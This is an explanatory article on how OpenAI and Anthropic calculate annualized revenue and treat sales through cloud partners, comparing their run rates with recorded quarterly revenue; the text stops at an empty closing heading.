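# How OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualized revenue and count sales made through cloud partners

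## What annualized revenue is and which figures are being compared

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Until November 2026, neither company was listed on a stock exchange or published regular accounts. People who wanted to know how fast the two were growing relied mostly on annualized revenue, which is sales from a few recent weeks or a month, scaled up to a full year. The companies announced some of these figures, and unnamed sources gave others to the press.

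In March 2026 the two companies' figures became close enough to compare directly. The Information, a technology news site, reported on March 4 that OpenAI had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue by the end of February, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic had just passed $19 billion, about double its level at the end of the year and 36% more than two weeks before. The Information attributed the $25 billion figure to one unnamed person and the $21.4 billion figure to two. Reuters repeated the OpenAI figures the same day in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) and noted that it could not verify them.

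OpenAI's figure is $6 billion higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable, mainly because the companies count sales made through other companies differently. In a second report that month, The Information found that both annualize revenue in much the same way (OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13). *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, The Decoder's summary of The Information's findings, explains how their treatment of cloud sales differs. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude to its cloud customers, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and books the cloud company's cut as an expense. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model on Azure, its cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the 20% it receives. So $100 of customer spending through these channels adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue but $20 to OpenAI's. Both methods follow US accounting rules, and The Decoder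 concluded that Anthropic's revenue probably looks higher than it would under OpenAI's method. How much higher depends on how much each company sells through the cloud platforms, which the headline figures don't show.

Differences in counting methods distort comparisons of growth rates somewhat less than comparisons of revenue levels. The Information put OpenAI's February annualized revenue at nearly four times that of a year earlier and Anthropic's at about 14 times. Each ratio compares a company with itself, so the effect of a consistent counting method largely cancels out, though not fully if the share of sales going through cloud partners changed a lot over the year.

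### Annualized revenue, recorded revenue and "ARR"

Annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue or run rate, expresses a company's pace of sales as a yearly amount, which the company will reach only if that pace holds for a year. Recorded revenue, by contrast, is what a company books for a past quarter or year under accounting rules, which for US companies are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

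A company's run rate can be much higher than the revenue it has recorded over the past year, as Anthropic's figures show. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the company recorded $4.73 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported $17 billion for the third, from the company's updated filing for its share sale. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in total over the nine months to September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month after that period ended, it gave its run rate as about $81 billion.

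Anthropic cautions in the same filing that run-rate revenue is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, that actual revenue may differ materially, and that the figure relies on internal data that nobody outside the company has verified. Accounting rules don't define a run rate, so each company writes its own definition. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment platform Augment, notes that companies usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes annualize recent bookings, meaning customer orders, whether or not the company has delivered anything yet. The meaning of one company's figure can also change over time. At the end of 2023, Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* described OpenAI's figure as the previous month's revenue times 12, a slightly different calculation from the one The Information described in 2026.

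The abbreviation "ARR" adds to the confusion. In the software business it normally means annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts that customers currently hold. A firm with 1,000 customers on contracts of $12,000 a year has $12 million of ARR, regardless of how much it sold in the last four weeks. But many people also use "ARR" for any annualized revenue, which then gets called "annual recurring revenue" too. Early in 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (reported in LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*). Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* called this $20 billion of "annual recurring revenue". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, used the same phrase in September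 for an OpenAI figure of nearly $70 billion, which later reports contradicted.

The distinction matters for AI companies because many of their customers pay for what they use and have not committed to future spending. Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked Anthropic's announcements on his blog, repeats an extreme example from the news site Axios. An unnamed consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million in one month after failing to limit its staff's use of Claude. Willison jokes that multiplying this by 12 adds $6 billion to run rate. The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but the arithmetic is right, and hardly any of that $6 billion would be contractually recurring revenue.

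### How the two companies sell

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell subscriptions. Individuals pay a fixed monthly fee for a better version of ChatGPT or for Anthropic's Claude Pro or Max plans, and employers buy similar plans for their staff. This income changes slowly because most subscribers stay from one month to the next.

Both companies also sell metered use. A developer or business connects its own software to a model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another) and pays according to how much text the model processes and generates. The broker InterCapital describes Anthropic's finances as a race between growth in metered revenue and a computing bill fixed by contract. Metered revenue can rise very quickly when a customer starts a large job and fall just as quickly when the job ends.

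Cloud partners are the remaining large sales channel, and they cause most of the difficulty in comparing the two companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to businesses and also offer them AI models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon can use Claude through Bedrock and pay for it on its ordinary Amazon bill, without a separate Anthropic account. Amazon collects the money, keeps part of it and passes the rest to Anthropic. Buying OpenAI's models through Azure is much the same for the customer, with Microsoft sending the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic count these sales differently in their revenue, as The Decoder described.

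OpenAI has one further source of income, advertising, which a spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2026 was "scaling rapidly".

OpenAI is best known for a consumer product and Anthropic for tools for programmers and businesses, but both now get most of their revenue from business customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* puts the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at more than 80%. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million for Anthropic over the 12 months to the end of September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million, according to the filing that EconoTimes summarized. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in November that the bulk of the company's current revenue comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Businesses are also the customers most likely to buy through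 a cloud company, so the question of how to count cloud sales concerns the larger part of both companies' sales.

### The run rates since the end of 2025

Most of Anthropic's figures come from its own announcements, which Willison collected with their dates. OpenAI's come mostly from reporters. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cited an investor for Anthropic's figure and an internal message for OpenAI's, in which Brockman told staff the run rate was $40 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's figure at more than $40 billion. For the autumn, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cited a *Wall Street Journal*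 report that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

In the table, "press" marks a figure that reached the public through reporters, usually from people they did not name.

| Date | Company | Annualized revenue | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | $21.4 billion | Press, unnamed sources (The Information) |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | about $9 billion | Company, announced in April 2026 (Willison) |
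| February 12, 2026 | Anthropic | $14 billion | Company (Willison) |
| End of February 2026 | OpenAI | over $25 billion | Press, unnamed source (The Information) |
| End of February 2026 | Anthropic | over $19 billion | Press (The Information) |
| April 6, 2026 | Anthropic | over $30 billion | Company (Willison) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over $47 billion | Company (Willison) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | over $65 billion | Press, unnamed investor (Axios) |
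| August 2026 | OpenAI | over $40 billion | Press, from an internal company message (Axios, PYMNTS) |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Press (Mills, Landymore) |
| October 31, 2026 | Anthropic | about $81 billion | Company, in a filing with the US securities regulator (EconoTimes) |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Press, unnamed sources (Landymore) |

The table leaves out the $70 billion that Mills first reported for OpenAI in September. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI was nearing $50 billion that month, while Bloomberg described $70 billion as the level OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year.

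Many of the entries are minimums, reported when a company "tops" or "crosses" a round number. The report sometimes comes weeks later, when the true figure has already changed. Anthropic announced its $47 billion at the end of May and said only that it had crossed that level "earlier this month". Because Anthropic could grow 36% in two weeks, a small mismatch in dates can change the comparison by billions of dollars. The end of February is one of the few dates for which both companies have a figure. The autumn figures are also fairly safe to compare. Anthropic's dates from October 31, and OpenAI's hardly changed between September and November.

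By the companies' own methods, Anthropic's annualized revenue overtook OpenAI's in the spring. Anthropic's May figure was already higher than the one Brockman gave OpenAI's staff in August. By autumn, Anthropic's figure was about $31 billion higher than OpenAI's, though that difference warrants the same caution as the one in March.

People disagreed about how far to trust the numbers. Willison argued in May that Anthropic's announcements were credible because the company made them while raising money, and lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* was more cautious about the summer figure, which came from a single source, was based on a very strong recent month, and appeared shortly before a share sale. A rough check against the later accounts suggests the leaked figure was about right.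 Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year, which falls between the $65 billion of July and the $81 billion of October 31, as expected if sales rose through the period. Outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's figures against a published prospectus.

### Where the share sales stand

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It may first submit a draft for the SEC to review confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted such a draft, and OpenAI submitted one the same month. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, said the profit margin Anthropic disclosed would become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's offering.

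From there the two timetables split. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and the company added its third-quarter results within days. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 under the ticker ANT. Investors in the offering had paid $83 a share, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. (The likeness to the $81 billion run rate is a coincidence. One is money from selling shares, the other a pace of sales to customers.)

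OpenAI has moved more slowly toward a public listing. Friar told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out 2026, as quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still trying to complete a private funding round of up to $20 billion, after investors had shown less interest than it hoped. OpenAI's prospectus remains confidential, so its definition of run rate comes from people who talked to reporters, while Anthropic's comes from a document for which Anthropic is legally answerable.

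## How a few weeks of sales become a yearly figure

OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, because 13 four-week periods make 52 weeks. Muppidi (2026), in *Anthropic's Revenue Math Comes Into Focus*, attributes this formula to a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances.

To annualize its revenue, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and one month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the results. Muppidi of The Information reported this in March, citing an unnamed source. In May, Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, described the same calculation, citing a source of her own (quoted in Willison, 2026).

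- OpenAI: 13 × total revenue of the last four weeks
- Anthropic: (13 × metered sales of the last 28 days) + (12 × monthly subscriptions)

Suppose a company makes $1 billion from metered sales in 28 days and $300 million a month from subscriptions. Anthropic's formula gives $13 billion plus $3.6 billion, or $16.6 billion. OpenAI's formula multiplies all revenue from the 28 days by 13. Subscriptions bring in about $276 million in that time, so the total is $1.276 billion and the yearly figure is $16.59 billion.

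Anthropic's prospectus has since confirmed the leaked definition. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the first public filing, on October 26, multiplies 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and adds subscription revenue times 12. The resulting figure, $81 billion, did not appear until an amendment on November 10. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the same calculation in that amendment. Muppidi's source spoke of API revenue, whereas Ehsan's account refers to "consumption fees", a broader term that could also cover usage charges on products that customers don't reach through the API.

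### Why four weeks take 13 and a month takes 12

Multiplying four weeks of sales by 13 covers 364 days, one short of a year. The missing day is worth about $70 million on a yearly figure of $25 billion. Multiplying by 12 would cover only 336 days and leave out about a month of sales.

Multiplying a calendar month's sales by 12 can distort the yearly figure because months differ in length. A company that sells $70 million of metered use every day takes in $1.96 billion in a 28-day February and $2.17 billion in March. Multiplying by 12 gives $23.5 billion and $26 billion, an apparent increase of nearly 11% in a month when daily sales did not change. Neither figure matches the $25.55 billion the company would take in over a year. The number of weekdays also matters for companies that sell mainly to businesses, because a month can have from 20 to 23 of them, while a four-week period always has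 20.

Subscriptions are different because customers pay the same price each month, however long the month is, and they pay it 12 times a year. Multiplying the $300 million in the example by 13 would add a thirteenth payment that no subscriber makes. OpenAI's formula avoids this error because it multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, and four weeks include slightly less than a month's worth of subscription revenue.

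The formulas differ in how quickly they count new subscribers. According to Muppidi's source, Anthropic bases its monthly subscription figure on the number of subscriptions active on the day of the calculation. If 100,000 people sign up that day at $20 a month, they immediately add $24 million to the run rate. OpenAI's formula would include only one day of their payments, which comes to less than $1 million after multiplication, and would take four weeks to reach the full $24 million. When subscriptions are growing, Anthropic's method is more up to date and gives a slightly higher number. Its figure would also fall faster if subscribers left.

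### Did OpenAI multiply by 12 or by 13?

The first reports in March 2026 gave a different multiplier for OpenAI. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), published on March 8, reported that OpenAI multiplies its income from the past four weeks by 12. Muppidi's newsletter of March 24 gave the multiplier as 13.

The later version is more likely to be right. Muppidi attributed it to someone with direct knowledge of the finances and explained that 13 times four weeks is a full year. The 12 could easily have come from treating four weeks as a month, as people who write about these figures often do. In April, Peers described annualized revenue in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* as "loosely speaking" the last month's revenue times 12, and Willison assumed the same about Anthropic until he saw the leaked formula.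 OpenAI may also have changed its method, since the description from the end of 2023 had it multiplying a month's revenue by 12.

Whether OpenAI multiplied four-week sales by 12 or 13 changes the February figure by about $2 billion, a third of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. If OpenAI reached $25 billion by multiplying by 13, its four-week sales were about $1.92 billion, and multiplying by 12 would have given $23.1 billion. If it multiplied by 12, its four-week sales were about $2.08 billion, and its full-year pace was $27.1 billion.

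The choice of multiplier doesn't affect the growth rate as long as OpenAI used the same one throughout. But if OpenAI had used 12 to calculate the $21.4 billion for the end of 2025 and 13 to calculate the $25 billion for February, about half of the reported 17% growth would have come from the change of multiplier. No source suggests that this happened, but outsiders could not have detected it.

### How the length of the window changes the answer

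The same GMT8 Press report says OpenAI's annualized revenue would have been around $30 billion if the company had used only its peak week. A $30 billion pace is about $577 million a week, while a $25 billion pace averages $481 million. If the peak week was one of the four, the other three averaged about $449 million, a pace of $23 billion. So a company could truthfully have reported annualized revenue of either $23 billion or $30 billion for the same month, depending on which weeks it multiplied.

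The report doesn't make clear whether the peak week was also the most recent one. Even if it was, ordinary growth can't explain the $30 billion figure. If sales grow 17% in two months, the last week of a four-week window is only about 3% above the window's average, and this week was 20% above. If sales had suddenly accelerated, $30 billion may be a better measure of OpenAI's sales at the end of February. The other possibility is that the week was unusual, perhaps because some large customers ran big jobs. This looks more likely than a lasting jump of that size, because OpenAI's run rate was still only a little over $40 billion in August, though the later figures don't prove it.

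A four-week window smooths out some of this noise, but in a fast-growing company it also lags behind the current pace. For example, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in about two weeks. If all of its sales were metered, its 28-day total rose from about $1.08 billion to $1.46 billion. The two windows shared roughly half their days, so the whole increase of about $385 million came from replacing the oldest two weeks with the newest two. Sales in the earlier window averaged about $540 million per two weeks. If sales were rising throughout, the oldest two weeks brought in less than that average, so the newest two were at least 70% above them, and Anthropic's pace at the end of February was already higher than $19 billion.

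Annualized figures based on longer windows lag much further behind current sales. Anthropic's announced run rate in May was over $47 billion. At about the same time, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok preferred to annualize the whole first half of the year, which gave about $31 billion. She used $4.8 billion for the first quarter and the $10.9 billion that the company then expected for the second. Annualizing the second quarter alone would have given $43.6 billion. Kwok called her choice conservative, and it is for valuing a company whose sales might fall back, but her figure was far below what customers were spending in May.

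Kwok also wrote that definitions of run-rate revenue "can be slippery". Anthropic's prospectus has removed much of that difficulty by tying the company to a publicly described 28-day window. The window's end date also matters. October 31 is a natural choice, but Anthropic made most of its earlier announcements on days that suited it, often alongside a funding round or a new contract. A company that announces its run rate only after good months can publish accurate figures that still give too favorable a picture.

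In 2025, Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's finances, argued in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At that readers of the business press could understandably think OpenAI had made, or would make, more than $10 billion that year and Anthropic more than $4 billion, because both companies had deliberately reported or leaked a month's revenue multiplied by 12. For example, OpenAI had just reached $12 billion in annualized revenue, which meant it had made about $1 billion in one month.

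Zitron is right that such a number is easy to mistake for money already earned. Both companies did pass the levels he mentioned, with 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion for OpenAI and around $4.5 billion for Anthropic, according to Muppidi. They did so because sales kept rising, which an annualized figure does not guarantee. Peers, whose own publication first reported many of these figures, complained in April that the habit of quoting annualized revenue was "getting old" and that the figure was not quite what investors needed to know. Muppidi thought the measure may be justified for companies growing this fast, although total revenue is what matters once they approach a public offering.

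### What the formulas assume about customers

Multiplying 28 days of sales by 13 assumes that customers will keep buying at the same rate for a year. That is fairly safe to assume for subscriptions but less so for metered sales, because customers who pay by usage can switch to a cheaper model, finish the job or run out of money for it.

Kwok's column has an example of the last of these. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by April. Suppose a customer budgets $12 million for the year and spends it evenly over the first four months. At $3 million a month, it adds about $36 million to its supplier's run rate, three times its budget for the year. By May the customer must find more money or stop spending. Kwok also cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft was cutting back its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,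 because costs were rising faster than budgets.

These cases show that large customers can cut back, but not that many of them did. Anthropic's run rate kept rising from May to October. The PitchBook analyst Rolfes told Morningstar that the company's revenue was "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which fits the evidence better than calling the sales either secure or about to vanish. By Ehsan's account of the filing, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, so one customer's change of plan now matters less than it used to. A change that affects many customers at once would still show up quickly.

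Something like that may have happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models, especially OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. This is an outsider's interpretation, and 45% in three months is still very fast growth. But customers who pay by use can shift their spending to a rival's better model within days, whereas annual contracts would delay the effect on revenue.

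According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run rate can swing around holidays. A quiet Christmas week is a quarter of a four-week window but only about a fiftieth of a year, so the formula exaggerates its effect. The run rate can also include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. The company expects its run rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

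Metered sales may become a larger part of Anthropic's calculation. Rolfes expects the company to drop subscriptions eventually, as customers give more work to software agents that use the models heavily. If so, the subscription part of Anthropic's formula, which is the steadier part, would shrink, and its method would become almost identical to OpenAI's.

### How much of the gap the formulas explain

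The companies' formulas for annualizing revenue explain very little of the difference between their figures. The arithmetic supports Muppidi, who wrote that the details should end speculation on the social network X that Anthropic's method was wildly different from OpenAI's or less valid.

The only real difference is that Anthropic counts subscriptions as they stand on the day, while OpenAI uses their average level over the past four weeks, which is about two weeks out of date. The effect on Anthropic's figure depends on how large its subscription business is and how fast it grows. Suppose subscriptions made up a fifth of its $81 billion run rate in October and grew at 14% a month, the rate Ehsan calculates for the whole run rate. OpenAI's formula would then lower Anthropic's figure by about $1 billion, or by about $2.4 billion if subscriptions made up half. Both amounts are small compared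 with the gap between the two companies, which was about $31 billion.

In February, when OpenAI was ahead, the effect narrowed the gap. Assuming the same one-fifth share and that subscriptions grew as fast as the rest of the business, OpenAI's formula would have reduced Anthropic's $19 billion by roughly $600 million, leaving it slightly further behind.

Even OpenAI's disputed multiplier has a bigger effect than this. If OpenAI were still multiplying four weeks of sales by 12 in the autumn, using 13 instead would raise its $50 billion figure to about $54 billion, still $27 billion behind Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) likewise finds that the biggest difference is in which sales each company counts.

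## Why annualized revenue exceeds the revenue recorded for the year

If a company's sales grow throughout the year, its annualized revenue in December will be higher than the revenue it recorded for that year, even if both figures are accurate. The annualized figure is based only on the latest sales, while recorded revenue also includes sales from earlier in the year, when the company was smaller. The size of the gap depends on how fast the company grew and when in the year most of the growth came.

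### The gap under steady growth

Suppose sales grow by the same percentage every day. If the pace of sales on January 1 is s dollars per year, the pace t years later is s × e^(gt), where the constant e is about 2.718 and g is the continuous yearly growth rate. This rate is the natural logarithm of the multiple by which sales grow over the year. If sales double, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

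- Run rate at the end of the year, when t = 1: s × e^g
- Revenue for the year, which is the pace added up from t = 0 to t = 1: s × (e^g − 1) ÷ g
- Run rate divided by revenue: g ÷ (1 − e^(−g))

The starting pace cancels out, so a small company and a large one with the same growth have the same ratio.

| Sales over the year | g | Year-end run rate ÷ year's revenue | Revenue if the year-end run rate is $10 billion |
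|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flat | 0 | 1.00 | $10.0 billion |
| Double | 0.69 | 1.39 | $7.2 billion |
| Triple | 1.10 | 1.65 | $6.1 billion |
| Grow ninefold | 2.20 | 2.47 | $4.0 billion |

If sales shrink, the ratio of run rate to the year's revenue falls below 1. A company whose sales halve over the year ends it with a run rate of 0.69 times its revenue for that year.

The formula uses the pace on the last day of the year, but published run rates lag about two weeks behind that. At slow growth the lag hardly changes the ratio, but for a company growing ninefold it lowers the ratio from 2.47 to about 2.27.

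### How the formula does on real figures

Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. The company recorded $4.585 billion of revenue that year, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, which takes the figure from the prospectus. In October, OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026 and a run rate of at least $70 billion at the end of the year, according to 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's 2025 figures, given earlier, allow a third comparison between run rate and revenue.

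| Company and year | Run rate at start | Run rate at end | Revenue by the formula | Actual or expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $6 billion | $21.4 billion | $12.1 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (October forecast) | $21.4 billion | $70 billion | $41 billion | $35 billion |

The formula gives the right order of magnitude each time, but its estimates are too low for both companies in 2025 and too high for OpenAI in 2026, mainly because neither company grew smoothly.

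Anthropic grew fastest early in 2025. Its quarterly revenue was about $0.38 billion, $0.79 billion, $1.38 billion and $2.04 billion. (The second figure is from Morningstar, and the third is from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The other two are calculated by subtraction from the totals in Sacra's profile.) Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then grew by 76% and 48%. Steady ninefold growth would have meant 73% every quarter. The run rate had reached $4 billion by July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, while steady growth would have put it between $3 billion and $3.6 billion. Anthropic therefore had high sales for more of the year than the formula assumes. The two-week lag in the published run rate accounts for about a third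 of the error.

OpenAI's growth in 2026 came late, after half the year had passed at a much lower level of sales. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put second-quarter growth at 18%. That implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the summer's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and agents that automate work for customers.

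The year-end run rate is about twice the year's revenue both for Anthropic in 2025 and in OpenAI's forecast for 2026, but the ratios result from different growth patterns. Anthropic grew ninefold, fastest early in the year, while OpenAI planned to grow a little over threefold, fastest at the end of the year.

OpenAI now looks likely to miss its year-end run-rate target of $70 billion, which Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, described as an effort to calm investors. November's run rate was about $50 billion, roughly 20% below internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, who cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI may still meet its revenue forecast. It brought in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at a $50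 billion pace would add $12.5 billion, for a total of almost exactly $35 billion. A smooth climb from $50 billion to $70 billion during the fourth quarter would have added nearly $15 billion, so the forecast was probably cautious or heavily rounded. Missing the run-rate target by $20 billion therefore reduces 2026 revenue by only about $2.5 billion. The missing growth would have come late in the year, so most of the effect would show up in 2027.

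### Checking the run rates against quarterly revenue

Quarterly revenue is a better check on a run rate than annual revenue, because revenue has less time to change in three months. Multiplying Anthropic's recorded revenue for a quarter by four gives the quarter's average pace as an annual figure, which should be close to a run rate based on weeks near the middle of that quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recorded revenue | Times four | Run rate during the quarter |
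|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | over $19 billion (end of February) |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | over $47 billion (May) |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion (July) |

The match is close in all three quarters. A run rate from the end of February covers the four weeks centered on mid-February, the middle of the quarter. The May figure covers weeks only slightly before the middle of its quarter.

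Because the July figure describes an earlier part of its quarter, it can be used to estimate sales in August and September. At a yearly pace of $65 billion, Anthropic would have taken in about $5.5 billion in July and, if sales had then stayed flat, about $16.4 billion over the quarter. It recorded $17.0 billion, only about $600 million more. That leaves about $11.4 billion for August and September together, a pace of $68 billion a year.

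So sales grew by roughly 3% or 4% a month in late summer, whereas the run rate had risen by more than 10% a month between the May and July announcements. If the July figure was really $67 billion (the source said only that it was above $65 billion), there was almost no growth in August and September. You and Bye warned in August that the dates and amounts behind such reports are too uncertain to take calculations like these literally. The sharp slowdown is better supported, because recorded quarterly growth also fell, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

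Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan, citing the filing, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%. Most of the slowdown must have come from slower growth in customer usage.

The October run rate of $81 billion is 19% above the third quarter's average pace. Ehsan puts the run rate at about $71 billion on September 30, which fits the estimate above, since growth of 3% or 4% a month from July's $65 billion leads to about $70 billion. If so, Anthropic's run rate rose more in October than in August and September combined. Just before these figures came out, Mowshowitz predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. October's growth supports that prediction, but it is only one month, and recorded revenue for the quarter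 will be a firmer test.

OpenAI's figures also pass this check, but the evidence is weaker. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, which matches the run rate Brockman gave staff in August, the middle of the quarter. Second-quarter revenue works out to about $27 billion a year, not far above the $25 billion reported for the end of February, so OpenAI barely grew in the spring. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes these quarterly figures to Friar's remarks and to what OpenAI has told investors. They do not come from published accounts. OpenAI also declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a method that adds active subscriptions to a projection of metered use, which sounds more like Anthropic's formula than like the 13-times rule The Information attributed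 to OpenAI in March.

### The critics, and the $30 billion figure

Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, thinks investors are wrong to focus on annualized revenue. According to 董, he compares the fixation to studying a kindergartner's report card. In his view, arguing over the technicalities of the metric avoids the bigger question of how much the two companies must sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

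Before the prospectus came out, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes complained in Morningstar's interview that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent and that nobody outside the company knew how it tracked them. In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the gap between the run rate and the revenue in the accounts would probably be the most discussed line in the prospectus. It advised investors to use net revenue, meaning revenue after the cloud partners' cut, instead of the run rate.

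Of the figures Anthropic had announced by April 6, that day's $30 billion run rate is at first sight the hardest to reconcile with its accounts. The company had recorded $4.7 billion in revenue in the quarter that had just ended, a pace of $18.9 billion a year. The run rate was nearly 60% higher.

The earlier run rates help to test the $30 billion figure. They suggest revenue of about $1 billion in January and $1.5 billion in February, which leaves about $2.2 billion of the quarter's total for March, or $26 billion a year. If sales kept growing at the same speed, sales in the four weeks before April 6 would have been at a pace of about $28 billion a year. That is slightly below Anthropic's figure, but the January estimate is rough enough to account for the difference. If Anthropic inflated the January and February run rates, $30 billion would be easier to believe, because the quarter's total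 is fixed and lower sales in those months would mean higher sales in March.

The second quarter is stronger evidence. If sales had stayed at an annualized pace of $30 billion from April to June, Anthropic would have recorded $7.5 billion in revenue, but it recorded $11.6 billion. The April figure was therefore far too low as a forecast of the following months.

The later accounts therefore bear out most of the growth that the run rates showed, which is good evidence against the suspicion that the numbers were hype. They are weaker evidence against Futurum Group's objection, because Anthropic counts the full price of cloud partners' sales in both its recorded revenue and its run rate. If only the net amount should count, both figures are too high by the same proportion. Rijo also points out that the 2026 quarters are unaudited.

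The accounts also don't resolve Damodaran's complaint, which was about relevance. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was slightly less than its operating expenses of $17.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter, which was $10.9 billion according to 凤凰网 and $13.5 billion according to Landymore, was bigger than its revenue. Either result is possible even when a company's run rate is accurate. Still, it is hard to answer Damodaran's question about how much the companies need to sell without knowing how much they sell now, and last year's revenue is a poor guide to current sales for a company that doubles in months.

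### What recorded revenue leaves out

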